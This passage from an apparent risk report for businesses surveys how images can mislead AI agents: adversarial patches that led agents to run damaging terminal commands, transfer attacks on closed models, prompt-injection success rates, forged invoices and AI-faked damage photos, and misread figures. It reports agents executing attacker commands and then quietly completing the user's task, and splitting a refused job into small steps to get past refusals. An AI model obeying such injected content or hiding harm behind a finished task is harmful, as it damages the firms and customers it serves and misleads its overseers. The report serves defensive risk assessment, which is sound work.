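### From the model's text to a changed computer

AgentHijack, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, tested whether each attack changed the computer's files or settings, whereas the shopping studies measured what an agent chose. The attacker controlled a picture on a web page that the agent visited during a legitimate task, and used it to try to make the agent open a terminal (a window for typing commands) and run a damaging command.

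The researchers combined 15 harmful goals, such as copying a private key, changing a settings file or deleting a folder, with two web pages and four legitimate tasks. They ran the resulting 120 cases once on each of five open models, for 600 runs in total. They measured the attack's success in three ways: whether the model's text contained the whole command, whether the parser accepted it as the intended action, and whether a check of the computer afterwards found the damage. The table gives the percentage of cases that succeeded by each measure.

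| Model | Text contained the command | Parser accepted the action | Computer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8 | 43.3 | 14.2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2 | 50.0 | 6.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| All | 84.5 | 47.0 | 20.3 |

The average combines very different results across models. Of the 122 attacks that changed the computer, 67 were on Qwen3.5-4B. UI-TARS produced the attacker's command every time but never did any damage.

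The drop from 84.5% to 47.0% came mostly from badly formed output. Aguvis often wrapped the command in an explanation or left part of it out, and UI-TARS tended to produce stray clicks instead. Liu and colleagues describe the text measure as offline in some places, so some of the drop may also come from the move from stored screenshots to a live page, where cropping and compression slightly alter the image.

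The rate fell again between the parser and the computer, from 47.0% to 20.3%. Agents typed into the wrong window, took steps in the wrong order or lacked permission. EvoCUA often kept inspecting the page without acting, and the Qwen models sometimes returned to the legitimate task.

Liu and colleagues report no case in which a safety check stopped the attack. The computer was protected mostly by the agent's mistakes in carrying out the commands, which are not a reliable safeguard. A more capable agent might carry out more of these commands, though it might also be better at recognising them as harmful. Results from the two Qwen models don't settle this, because the larger one was harder to attack at every stage.

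Some agents also finished the user's task after the attack. In one run, the user wanted help installing a program. The agent opened a terminal, ran the attacker's command, copied a file to a place the attacker had chosen, and then carried on with the installation. A manager who checked only whether the program was installed would have found nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues don't say how often agents finished the task after an attack.

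Several features of the test limit what it can tell a business:

- The models were small and open, with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters.
- The researchers trained each patch on the same model they then attacked, so the study contains no evidence of transfer.
- The patch was in a fixed position on pages the researchers controlled. In a separate check, it produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials in that position and in none of 96 trials when they moved it.
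- All four honest tasks already required a terminal, which the wholesaler's agent doesn't have.
- The patch could alter each colour value by about 32 steps, at least twice the limit in the other studies, so a person might notice it more easily.

The dependence on position offers less protection than it appears to. Seip and Hein's photos worked in different positions because the researchers had included those positions in the computation, and another attacker could do the same. On a scanned invoice, the attacker decides where everything goes, although the firm's software may crop or shrink the page.

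### Whether the attacks reach closed models

For a firm that uses a closed model, the best recent evidence comes from tests of the model's image descriptions. In these tests, an attacker alters a photo so that the model describes something else. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) gives an example in which a model described a scene with ducks as a rusty metal object in water.

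Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhao and colleagues tested the newer models in the table. Both teams computed their images on open models, without sending anything to the closed models beforehand. Both used 100 pairs of pictures and a limit of 16 steps. An attack counted as a success if another AI model judged the tested model's description similar enough to the attacker's picture. The last column uses a stricter test: the description had to include every keyword chosen for that picture. All figures are percentages.

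| Closed model | Description similar to the attacker's picture | Description included every keyword |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 48 |

Attacks therefore often transfer to current closed models, but the attacker controls the general subject of the description much better than its details. Success also depends on how much the attacker may alter the picture. Zhao and colleagues succeeded 44% to 51% of the time on three GPT-6 models with a limit of 8 steps, and at most 20% of the time with a limit of 4. In a larger test with 1,000 pairs at the 16-step limit, they succeeded 53% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol, somewhat below the figures in the table.

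A newer model isn't necessarily safer, so a firm that upgrades its model has reason to test it again. Both teams also tried an older method called M-Attack. Its success rate fell from 96% on GPT-5 to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The comparison is rough because the teams used different judges and partly different pictures, but scoring alone is unlikely to explain gaps that large.

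Ordinary image compression doesn't reliably remove the changes either. After Zhao and colleagues saved their pictures as moderately compressed JPEG files, the attack still worked on three older models, succeeding 97% of the time on GPT-4o, 82% on Gemini 2.5 and 68% on Claude 3.7.

There is less evidence about actions, and two studies from April 2026 got different results. Seip and Hein tried their product photos on two small closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano, and the agents chose the seller's product hardly more often than usual. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) asked agents for the cheaper of two products, but altered the photo of the more expensive one and left the prices visible. Two agents built on open models chose the more expensive product about 80% of the time, compared with 4% before the change. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet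 chose it 35% to 41% of the time, up from 2%.

Qian and Kang tested an easier attack than Seip and Hein did. Their attacker knew the page layout, and the model made a single choice between two products instead of working through a whole shopping task. Seip and Hein's attacker had four rivals and no control over position. Seip and Hein's result is probably the better guide to a real shop, although the closed models they tested were small and cheap.

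### Which firms are exposed

A firm that runs an open-weight model should assume that a skilled attacker can compute an image that makes the model produce a chosen command. A firm that runs a fine-tuned version should assume the same, with somewhat less certainty. Whether the command does harm depends on the parser and on what the agent is allowed to do. The attacker has to know or guess which model the firm uses, but can target several models with one image, so keeping the model's name secret gives only modest protection.

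With a closed model, the risk depends on what the attacker needs the model to produce. No attack in these studies transferred an exact command, account number or address to a closed model. Aichberger and colleagues couldn't do it even between two closely related open models. For such details, written instructions in the image remain the attacker's better method. The evidence is much more worrying for a firm whose agent acts on a general impression of a picture, such as "this plate is broken" or "this is the best product". A buyer should also ask the vendor whether an open model handles the images first, because using a closed model after it wouldn't prevent an attack like the one on GPT-4V's captioner.

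If the wholesaler ran a fine-tuned version of an open model, a dishonest supplier could download the original model and adjust the logo on an invoice until the model requested a payment to another account. The supplier could test the invoice privately as often as necessary before sending it. This example is an extrapolation, because these agent studies used web pages and desktop screens, not invoices.

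If the wholesaler used a closed model, the 600 customer photos would be the weaker point. A customer could alter a picture of an intact plate so that the model described a broken one, and that might be enough to get a refund. With an average refund of $60, though, most dishonest customers would find it easier to fake a photo of a broken plate.

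## False images and misread images

A customer who wants a refund for an intact plate can photograph it and ask an image generator to add a crack. The wholesaler's agent correctly reads the result as a picture of a cracked plate, follows the firm's rule to refund cracked plates, and sends $60. This fraud requires neither an instruction in the picture nor pixels computed to steer a model.

Training and filters against prompt injection don't help here, because they are meant to stop an agent from obeying anyone except its owner, and this agent obeyed only its owner. An agent can do its job while ignoring every instruction in an image, but it still has to rely on what the image shows, because the firm has asked it to act on that. These defenses also don't help when the image is accurate and the model misreads it.

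### Forged invoices and receipts

The most expensive forgery for the wholesaler would probably be a real invoice with the bank account changed. A criminal who has broken into the packaging supplier's email can take the invoice for 400 cartons, replace the account number and send it on. The quantity, price and due date are still correct. The wholesaler may not find out until weeks later, when the supplier asks about the missing payment.

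Criminals were changing the bank details on invoices long before AI, and the available figures don't count this fraud separately. ICAEW (2025), the accountancy institute for England and Wales, reported that software from the fintech company Ramp had flagged more than $1 million in fraudulent invoices within 90 days. Ramp sells that software, and the total doesn't separate invoices with changed bank details from invoices for goods that never existed.

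AppZen, an expense auditing company, tracks what share of the fake documents it catches were made with AI. The share rose from zero in March 2025 to about 14% that September. By mid-May 2026 it had reached 70.8%, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud*. AppZen had by then caught 1,471 AI-made receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, totaling $148,143.

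The 70.8% describes how people now make fake receipts, not how common fakes are. AppZen's co-founder told Treasury News Network that fakes remain an extremely small share of all receipts and are deliberately kept below companies' limits for automatic approval (*Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*). The average fake in AppZen's count is about $101, which fits that description. A firm that lets an agent approve small claims without review should expect dishonest claims to cluster just below the limit.

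### Faked photos of damage

Businesses now accept pictures of many things they once inspected in person. The law firm Debevoise gives passports, cheques, receipts and damaged cars as examples in *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026).

Some Chinese shopping platforms automatically approve refund requests that meet criteria such as a price limit and certain keywords, and in some cases the customer keeps the goods. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 merchants and platform workers about fraud under these rules. Merchants who suspected a fake asked for more evidence, such as a video from several angles, but customers often refused. Proving the fraud could cost more than the product was worth, and with fresh food there was nothing left to inspect. The interviews show how the fraud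 works but not how often it happens.

Several of the figures for other retailers come from Forter, which sells fraud prevention. Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams* (2026) reports Forter's finding that AI-generated damage claims are the fastest-growing form of return abuse, but a growth rate alone doesn't show how many fake photos there are. Home of Direct Commerce's *80 per cent of retail fraud uses AI and returns abuse rising* describes an $800,000 fraud ring that Forter stopped. Its members bought cheap items, generated pictures of them broken, collected instant refunds and kept the goods. At the wholesaler's average refund of $60, reaching $800,000 would take more than 13,000 claims.

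Other fakes are crude, but catching them can still depend on a person looking at the picture. The head of the bedding company Boll & Branch spotted one because the rip in a set of sheets didn't look like torn cotton and one of the photos carried an AI watermark. A review of recent customer tickets then turned up a handful more, according to Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg* (2026).

British insurers publish much larger sums, but these cover every kind of fraud they detect:

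- Aviva found more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, according to Recamara, in *Aviva detects record £233 million in fraud*. The total includes the newly acquired Direct Line brands, so it doesn't compare cleanly with earlier years.
- Admiral detected £86.8 million in fraudulent claims in 2025, up 71% from £50.9 million the year before, according to autotrade.ie's *AI being used for fraudulent vehicle insurance claims*.
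- Allianz UK (2026) counted more than 34,200 cases in a year, worth nearly £174 million.

These totals don't show what share involved altered images, but the insurers give examples. Admiral describes a photo of a designer watch that someone had altered with an AI filter to show damage, and a damaged car that appeared in two claims with different number plates. It calls many of the altered images amateurish. Allianz found fraudsters taking photos of other people's cars from the internet and adding damage with AI. The totals would also rise if insurers looked harder for fraud, and insurers have a reason to publicise them because doing so may deter other customers.

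### How well people and software spot fakes

Having a person check the image may not help much. In a study by the consultancy Milliman, people did no better than chance at telling AI-altered photos of damaged vehicles from real ones, and *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud* reports that this was also true of experienced professionals.

In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with documents. They had AI coding agents change the names, addresses and identifying numbers in 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms, producing 134 forged PDFs that kept the original fonts and layouts. Three people with experience of reviewing loans then judged the files without being told that any were forged.

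Of the reviewers' 132 judgements, 14 (10.6%) cited a real sign of forgery. In all 14, the sign was a mismatch between two numbers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. None of the visual clues they reported was real. Several reviewers thought the shaded bands in the background of a savings statement looked inconsistent, but the bank's genuine statements have the same bands. The researchers could find no mismatched numbers in 31 files, and the reviewers cited no real sign of forgery in those files.

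The study is small, included no genuine files for comparison, and comes from Scam.ai, a fraud-detection company. Still, it suggests that comparing a document's contents with other information is more useful than examining the document more closely.

Software that looks for traces of AI generation also has gaps. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine existing detectors on documents such as receipts and invoices. Some fakes were entirely AI-generated, and others were real documents in which an AI model had changed an amount, a date or a key term. Half the images in each set were genuine, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the percentage of images the detectors classified correctly.

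| Fake images | Nine existing detectors, lowest to highest | Detector the researchers trained on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document, made with Seedream 4.5 | 50.1–99.5 | 95.7 |
| Whole document, made with GPT-Image-2 | 47.0–74.2 | 83.9 |
| Photographed document, edited with Seedream 4.5 | 50.2–99.2 | 99.5 |
| Photographed document, edited with Nano Banana 2 | 45.0–54.9 | 60.6 |
| Digital document, edited with Nano Banana 2 | 17.5–51.1 | 50.0 |
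| Average of all 17 sets | 50.6–70.2 | 85.3 |

A fraudster chooses which generator to use, so the worst results matter more than the average. Even the detector trained on documents did little better than guessing on edits made by Nano Banana 2, a widely available Google model. The scores far below 50% are for digital documents that had never been photographed. The existing detectors were trained mainly on photographs and may have mistaken genuine digital files for fakes.

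Detectors also raise false alarms. In a smaller test, Fu and colleagues set six detectors to accept 95% of genuine images. The best of them caught 59% of the AI-made documents, compared with 73% of AI-made pictures of ordinary scenes. At that setting, the wholesaler would flag about 100 genuine invoices a month, which someone would have to check.

Detectors built specifically for forged documents may do better. The one in *DocShield* (2026) scored 93.2% in its developers' own test, on a measure that combines missed fakes and false alarms. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) found that publicly available generators could imitate the look of an identity document but not its structural and forensic details. This is less reassuring for the wholesaler than for a bank that examines passports closely, because invoices have no holograms and every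 supplier designs its own invoices.

### What a provenance record can prove

Another approach is to record where an image came from when someone makes it. C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets a camera or editing program attach a signed record to a file. The record lists what made the image and any later changes, and includes a digital fingerprint of the contents. If someone alters the pixels without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches.

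A valid provenance record can prove that a particular company's device or software signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Some AI companies also attach records that identify their generators' pictures as AI-made, which can expose a fake if its maker leaves the record in place.

A camera's signed record can't prove that the picture shows the truth. A customer could photograph a plate that broke last year, or a screen displaying a fake, and the camera would sign either picture. A missing record doesn't prove that an image is fake, because screenshots don't keep the record, many programs drop it when they compress an image, and many office scanners never create one. If the wholesaler rejected every image without a record, it would probably reject most of its honest invoices.

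A record or watermark that identifies an image as AI-made doesn't prove that the claim is false. In a staff survey that PYMNTS covers, some employees had used AI to recreate a receipt they had lost. An agent can reasonably stop and refer a claim with a marked image to a person, but it shouldn't treat the absence of a mark as a reason to pay.

### Misread numbers

An agent can also act on false information when no one has tried to deceive it. A stain can make a 3 look like an 8. Accountants often write negative amounts in brackets, so a credit note for (300.00) means the supplier owes the wholesaler $300. If the model misses the brackets, the agent pays the supplier $300, and the wholesaler ends up $600 worse off than it should be. A bar chart may not show exact figures, so the model has to estimate them from the heights of the bars.

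Older OCR programs often turned a smudge into an obvious error, such as a symbol in the middle of a number. A vision-language model has learned to produce likely text, so it may replace the smudge with a plausible digit. The parser then receives a well-formed number whether or not that digit is correct.

*ReceiptBench*, a test introduced in *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026), uses 10,000 financial documents, nearly all in English. Additional training reduced fabrication and made the models' arithmetic more consistent, but they still had trouble with nested layouts, such as an invoice that lists a discount beneath each item. The researchers masked all personal information, which limits what the test can show about how well models read names.

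The wholesaler would have to measure its error rate on its own invoices rather than rely on a benchmark score, because the rate depends on its suppliers' layouts and scan quality. The rates in the following example are assumptions.

### Wrong payments among 2,000 invoices

Each payment depends on four fields that the model reads from the invoice: payee, account number, amount and due date. Suppose the model misreads each field with probability p, and that the errors are independent. The expected number of wrong payments a month is then:

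2,000 × (1 − (1 − p)⁴)

At an error rate of 0.5% per field, this comes to about 40.

Suppose the firm checks invoices against its purchase orders, which record what it ordered, from whom and at what price. Suppose also that 90% of invoices have a purchase order and that, for those invoices, the check stops 95% of payments with a wrong payee or amount. The check then stops 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of all such payments.

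| Error rate per field | Wrong payments a month before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 5 |
| 0.5% | 40 | 23 |
| 2% | 155 | 88 |

Matching removes less than half the errors because a purchase order doesn't normally contain the supplier's bank account or the exact payment date. Of the 23 wrong payments that remain at 0.5%, about 10 have a wrong account number, 10 a wrong date and 3 a wrong payee or amount. The wrong dates usually cost little. The bank may reject some of the wrong account numbers, but the firm would have to check each account against its own supplier records to catch the rest before payment.

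Matching invoices to orders does catch most of the errors that could cost the most. If a lost decimal point turns $1,200.00 into $120,000, the company would overpay the supplier by $118,800, the value of 99 average invoices, but the amount would clearly not match the order. Nothing in this process would stop the same error on the 10% of invoices that have no order.

In practice, errors also tend to cluster. If the model misreads one supplier's layout, it will probably misread that supplier's next invoice in the same way. A firm could therefore go months with few errors and then take on a new supplier whose every invoice the model misreads.

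Matching invoices against orders stops a forged invoice for cartons that nobody ordered, but it doesn't stop a real carton invoice on which a forger has changed the bank account, because the payee, goods and amount all agree with the order.

### Clicks on the wrong button

A computer-use agent can choose the right action and still click in the wrong place. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a security problem. A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its authority. Here, the agent has permission to click but is wrong about what is under the pointer. The model may have misjudged the position, someone may have altered the screenshot, or the screen may have changed since the screenshot was taken.

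To demonstrate the second cause, the researchers built a dashboard whose buttons included "Acknowledge Alert" and "Admin: Reset Credentials". Eight lines of code swapped the pictures of these two buttons in the screenshot but not on the real screen. When the researchers' script clicked where the screenshot showed the harmless "Acknowledge Alert" button, the dialog for resetting credentials opened. The demonstration assumes that an attacker already controls the agent's software. It involved no AI model and doesn't show how often agents misclick by themselves.

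The paper's figure for how often agents' actions miss their target is probably wrong. It cites *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) for a rate of 56.7%. The best single model in that study completed 43.3% of its tasks, so it failed 56.7%. A task can fail for many reasons, such as running out of steps, so this isn't a rate of wrong clicks. The paper also cites a test on professional software in which the best model, Qwen2.5-VL, found the right spot 43.6% of the time. That model dates from early 2025, and newer agents are probably much more accurate.

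The researchers propose a separate program that checks the part of the screen around each click and the model's stated reason for clicking. On 260 real screenshots, it caught 87% of simulated wrong clicks but also blocked 11% of correct ones. It works best when a button's appearance shows that it is dangerous. In 20 invented scenarios with plain buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", the image check caught no harmful clicks, and only the check on the model's reasons separated harmful clicks from harmless ones. The program also ignores typed text, so it wouldn't catch an agent typing $12,000 instead of $1,200.

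This risk arises only when the agent finds its controls in a screenshot, so it depends on images more than most risks do. The wholesaler's agent avoids it when it schedules payments, because it calls a named function instead of clicking a button.

### Harmless instructions with harmful results

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai et al., 2026) introduces OS-Blind, a set of 300 desktop tasks in which the user's request is harmless but carrying it out does harm. In one task, a teacher asks the agent to copy feedback from a file into a student's essay, but the file contains abuse. In others, the agent forwards a document containing passwords to someone outside the organization.

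Each agent attempted every task three times, and the researchers counted the task as harmful if any attempt did harm. The rate was 73.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 48.0% for Claude 4.5 Opus, and above 90% for every open model. The rates for a single attempt would be lower.

Only some of this harm comes from the agent's own mistakes. Fifty tasks use forged pop-ups, which are visual prompt injections, and another 109 involve dangers such as fake login pages, scam emails and gambling sites. In the remaining 141, the harm comes mainly from what the agent does, though some also contain planted malicious scripts. Sonnet did harm in 62.4% of these tasks and Opus in 40.4%.

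The agents in OS-Blind worked only from screenshots, but many of their failures had little to do with misreading them. Opus correctly identified a page as a gambling site and still wrote a trading guide for it. In other tasks, it read abusive messages accurately and forwarded them. OS-Blind is therefore better evidence about agents' judgement than about how well they read images.

The study also shows why safety training aimed at hostile instructions helps little here. The rate of harm fell substantially when the researchers rewrote the requests to be openly malicious. When the Claude models refused, they nearly always did so at the first step, and they rarely reconsidered once they had started work. An agent asked to process today's refunds has no reason to refuse at the first step, and it may not encounter a false photo until many steps later.

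Dividing the work among several agents increased the rate of harm. On 43 tasks that Sonnet had previously refused, it did harm in 27.9% when given the original request again and in 79.1% when given the same job as a list of small steps. A firm that has one agent read invoices and another make the payments could have the same problem, because the second agent isn't given the reason for the payment.

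Adding a safety instruction helped some models. On 50 tasks where Opus had done harm in all three attempts, the instruction cut its rate of harm from 100% to 50%, but Sonnet's fell only from 98% to 84%. A separate monitoring system, MirrorGuard, reduced harm much further on one open model, partly by refusing too much, including 17 of 36 ordinary tasks.

### Refunds outside the rules and wrong messages

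Suppose the wholesaler gives refunds only within 30 days of delivery. On April 20, a customer sends a photo of a cracked plate and a screenshot of a delivery note dated 03/04. The goods arrived on March 4, 47 days earlier, but the model reads the date as April 3. The agent calculates that 17 days have passed, issues the refund and tells the customer that the claim meets the firm's policy. The customer has done nothing dishonest. Unless someone corrects the agent, it may make the same mistake with every delivery note in that format.

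A misread image can cause harm even when no payment is involved. For example, a customer might send a photo of a dish's label and ask whether the dish is safe in an oven at 220 degrees. The label gives a limit of 120, but the model reads it as 220, and the agent replies that the dish is safe. The error doesn't appear in the firm's accounts because no money moved, but the customer may be hurt and the firm may be held responsible for the agent's statement.

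False images are harder to catch in an audit than misread ones. If an agent misreads the date on a delivery note, an auditor can find the error by comparing the agent's log with the note. But if a customer fakes a crack in a photo of an intact plate, the same comparison would show no error, because the log matches the photo and the refund followed the rules.

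## Estimating how often an image will cause a harmful action

A firm can put a rough yearly figure on the danger from hostile images by multiplying three quantities:

expected loss = hostile images received × chance that one succeeds × loss per success

A hostile image is one that someone made or altered to manipulate the agent, whether with an instruction, pixels computed to mislead the model, or false evidence. Honest images that the model misreads need a separate calculation, because that one must include every image the agent receives.

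The wholesaler's agent receives 2,600 images a month, or 31,200 a year. If 1 in 1,000 is hostile, it receives about 31 hostile images a year. If 1% of those succeed, the firm should expect about 0.3 successful attacks a year, or about one every three years. Both rates are guesses until the firm has some evidence for them.

### Attacks seen in use

Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injections Sublime Security, an email security company, was seeing in real email tried to make an AI security tool judge a malicious email harmless. In one case the company describes, the attacker hid the text of a successful newsletter in a phishing email. A security specialist told IT Brew about a few dozen different cases in one week that used type too small for people to notice, but the specialist had not seen the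 trick work.

Few firms are known to have lost anything this way. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) reported a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection. Darktrace sells protection against such attacks, so it has no reason to play them down.

On October 26, 2026, Sublime Security reported a case much closer to the wholesaler's, an invoice fraud campaign that added prompt injection aimed at AI agents handling email. At least one group of criminals therefore now expects an agent to read its invoices. But a firm can't estimate from one campaign what share of its own invoices will be malicious.

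The attacks on spam filters used text, such as tiny type or copied newsletters. The image attacks in the earlier sections, such as those on Comet and Gemini CLI, were demonstrations by researchers. None of this gives a rate for instructions inside images, so the wholesaler's 1 in 1,000 remains an assumption. The rate could also rise quickly, because attackers have more reason to use images as more firms filter the text of their email.

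Even text attacks are hard to count. In September, Microsoft (2026) described a large phishing campaign that used invisible characters, a technique also known from prompt injection research. The attackers used the characters to split up words such as "funding" so that ordinary email filters would miss them, not to instruct an AI model. A firm that counted every invisible character as an attack on its agent would get far too high a number.

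Criminals already send false evidence in bulk. Microsoft (2026) reported a single campaign of more than a million emails, in which the sender posed as the target company's chief executive and asked the accounts payable department to pay nearly $50,000. To support the request, the email included a forged conversation with the software company ServiceNow and a fabricated invoice. The campaign targeted people, but an agent that handles a firm's accounts payable inbox would receive these emails too.

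### Why published success rates disagree

Researchers disagree even more about the chance that an attack succeeds. Reported success rates for several well-known attacks on computer-use agents are between 42% and 98%. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tried versions of these attacks on two newer models and recorded no successes in 140 runs.

Part of the disagreement disappears when the older results are listed by model. Saban collected these figures from RL-Hammer, RedTeamCUA, WASP, TRAP and a study of pop-ups.

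| Attack | Model attacked | Reported success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | GPT-4o | 98 |
| RL-Hammer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 |
| Pop-ups | GPT-4o | 86 (clicked the pop-up) |
| RedTeamCUA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 |
| RedTeamCUA | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42.9 |
| WASP | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3 (took a step towards the attacker's goal) |
| TRAP | Average of six models | 25 |
| TRAP | GPT-5 | 13 |

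The high figures come mostly from models that few firms would now choose, and they use different definitions of success. In WASP, 58.3% of attacks got the agent to take a step toward the attacker's goal, but only 0% to 17%, depending on the model, achieved that goal.

Saban built eight mock websites, including a bank, a shop and a staff portal, and planted hostile instructions in them. The exact wording of most earlier attacks was never released, so Saban wrote new versions by hand from the descriptions in the papers. A detector watched for planted markers, such as a made-up employee number in text the agent typed. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the injected goal.

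Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took no harmful action in the 140 runs, which puts the true rate for attacks like these below about 2.6%. Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when its standing instructions told it to follow any notices on the page. Saban concludes that the resistance comes from the model's training and doesn't depend on a firm writing good instructions.

Saban considered three reasons for the zero result. First, the models might never have received the attacks because the test program cut off long pages, but placing the attacks at the top of the page made no difference. Second, the models might be good at ignoring anything unrelated to their task. Saban prefers the third explanation, which is the wording of the attacks. Handwritten attacks resemble the ones that AI companies train their models to reject, whereas RL-Hammer used a program that learned by trial and error which text works,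 and such text can look quite unlike a normal request.

There is little evidence for that last explanation. Saban also ran a simple automated attacker that changed its wording at random and kept what worked. It scored 0 out of 100, which doesn't support the idea that wording is what matters. However, it had only five tries at each combination of task and attack, so a better-trained attacker might still succeed. The newer models may also be harder to attack. In Anthropic's browser tests, which Saban cites, the attack success rate fell from 49.36% on Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% on Sonnet 4.6.

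Saban ran 50 further tests with the web pages from Cao and colleagues' VPI-Bench. The agents started on the attacker's task in 1 of 30 runs with pop-ups and in 5 of 20 runs with instructions in emails or Messenger chats.

None of these attempts completed the attack. In most of them, the agent went to an outside site such as Google Drive and could get no further because it had no login. Saban points out that an attacker could make some of the attempts succeed by hosting a fake login page instead. With only 20 runs, the true rate of attempts could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. Saban's test program normally gives the model a text description of the page along with the screenshot, so the models may have received the words as both text and image. Still, the result fits Cao and colleagues' finding that older models were also bad at recognising a hostile request in an email.

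The 0 out of 140 has other limits:

- Saban left out one banking task because the correct answer had changed during the study. On that task, both models had stopped work after a banner falsely told them the job was done. With the task included, the result is 2 out of 158, and the true rate could be as high as 4.5%.
- By the paper's own counts, four of the 140 runs seem to have contained no attack. Removing them raises the upper limit only to 2.7%.
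- GPT-5.4 ran out of steps on all ten of its email replies in one set of tests, so its resistance there proves little.
- The tests covered only websites. When Saban gave the same two models malicious instruction files for a programming job, the best attack succeeded in 40 out of 40 runs on Sonnet 4.6 and 79 out of 100 on GPT-5.4.

The last of these matters most to a business that reads documents. Saban thinks developers have trained their models hardest against attacks on web pages, because researchers test those most. This study included no scanned invoices, and a firm can't assume that the models would resist an attack in an invoice as well as they resist one on a web page. Saban also warns against citing the benchmark as proof that agents are safe in real use. It is good evidence only that a crude handwritten attack on a web page now usually fails against these two models.

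### What Anthropic reports about its own models

Developers publish their own rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is unusually detailed on prompt injection, and some of its tests come from an outside company, Gray Swan.

Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. It selected 1,804 submitted attacks that worked across several models and built a benchmark of 37 scenarios around them. The attackers try to make the agent do serious harm, such as sending out private data, deleting files or making unintended payments. The figures below are the percentage chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the given number of attempts.

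| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

Among other companies' models, the best result within 15 attempts was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, while the other companies' products may have had theirs. The gap between developers is therefore probably real, although Anthropic chose to publish this benchmark about its own product.

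The 1.0% for Fable 5.1 is an average over very different kinds of work. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a graphical interface, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called named functions. Until the wholesaler has its own results, 4.1% is a safer starting point than 0.0%, even though its agent calls named functions. The hostile material in the function-calling tests presumably came back from a tool as text, whereas the wholesaler's would arrive as a picture.

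A rate also depends on who is attacking. In July, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. By September the figure was 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results. The test setup also changed slightly, but the new attacks probably caused most of the increase.

In a more extreme example from the same card, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 programming scenarios, and 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and 90.93% of its attempts succeeded on the same scenarios. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real life because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. But a low success rate for older attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist a determined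 attacker with new ones, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security.

This kind of attacker succeeded less often against graphical interfaces. In 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each, 2 of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, or 0.07%. Those two were in different scenarios, though, so an attacker who made 200 attempts per scenario succeeded at least once in 2 of the 14.

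Anthropic tested agents that work in a web browser on 110 scenarios, with 10 attack attempts each. Some attacks reached the model through screenshots and others through the page's text. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, across 10 scenarios. No attempts succeeded when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were on.

When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as touching on a dangerous subject, an older Claude model answers instead. This happened in about 16% of the browser attempts, and those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successes. An invoice for cartons should rarely trigger such a filter, but an invoice for laboratory chemicals might.

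Anthropic has since replaced this model with Claude Fable 5.2, announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews the new system card part by part, and the card has its own section on prompt injection. A firm that uses Fable 5.2 should start from the results in that section rather than the figures for 5.1.

### From one attempt to many

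An attacker rarely has to stop after one try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

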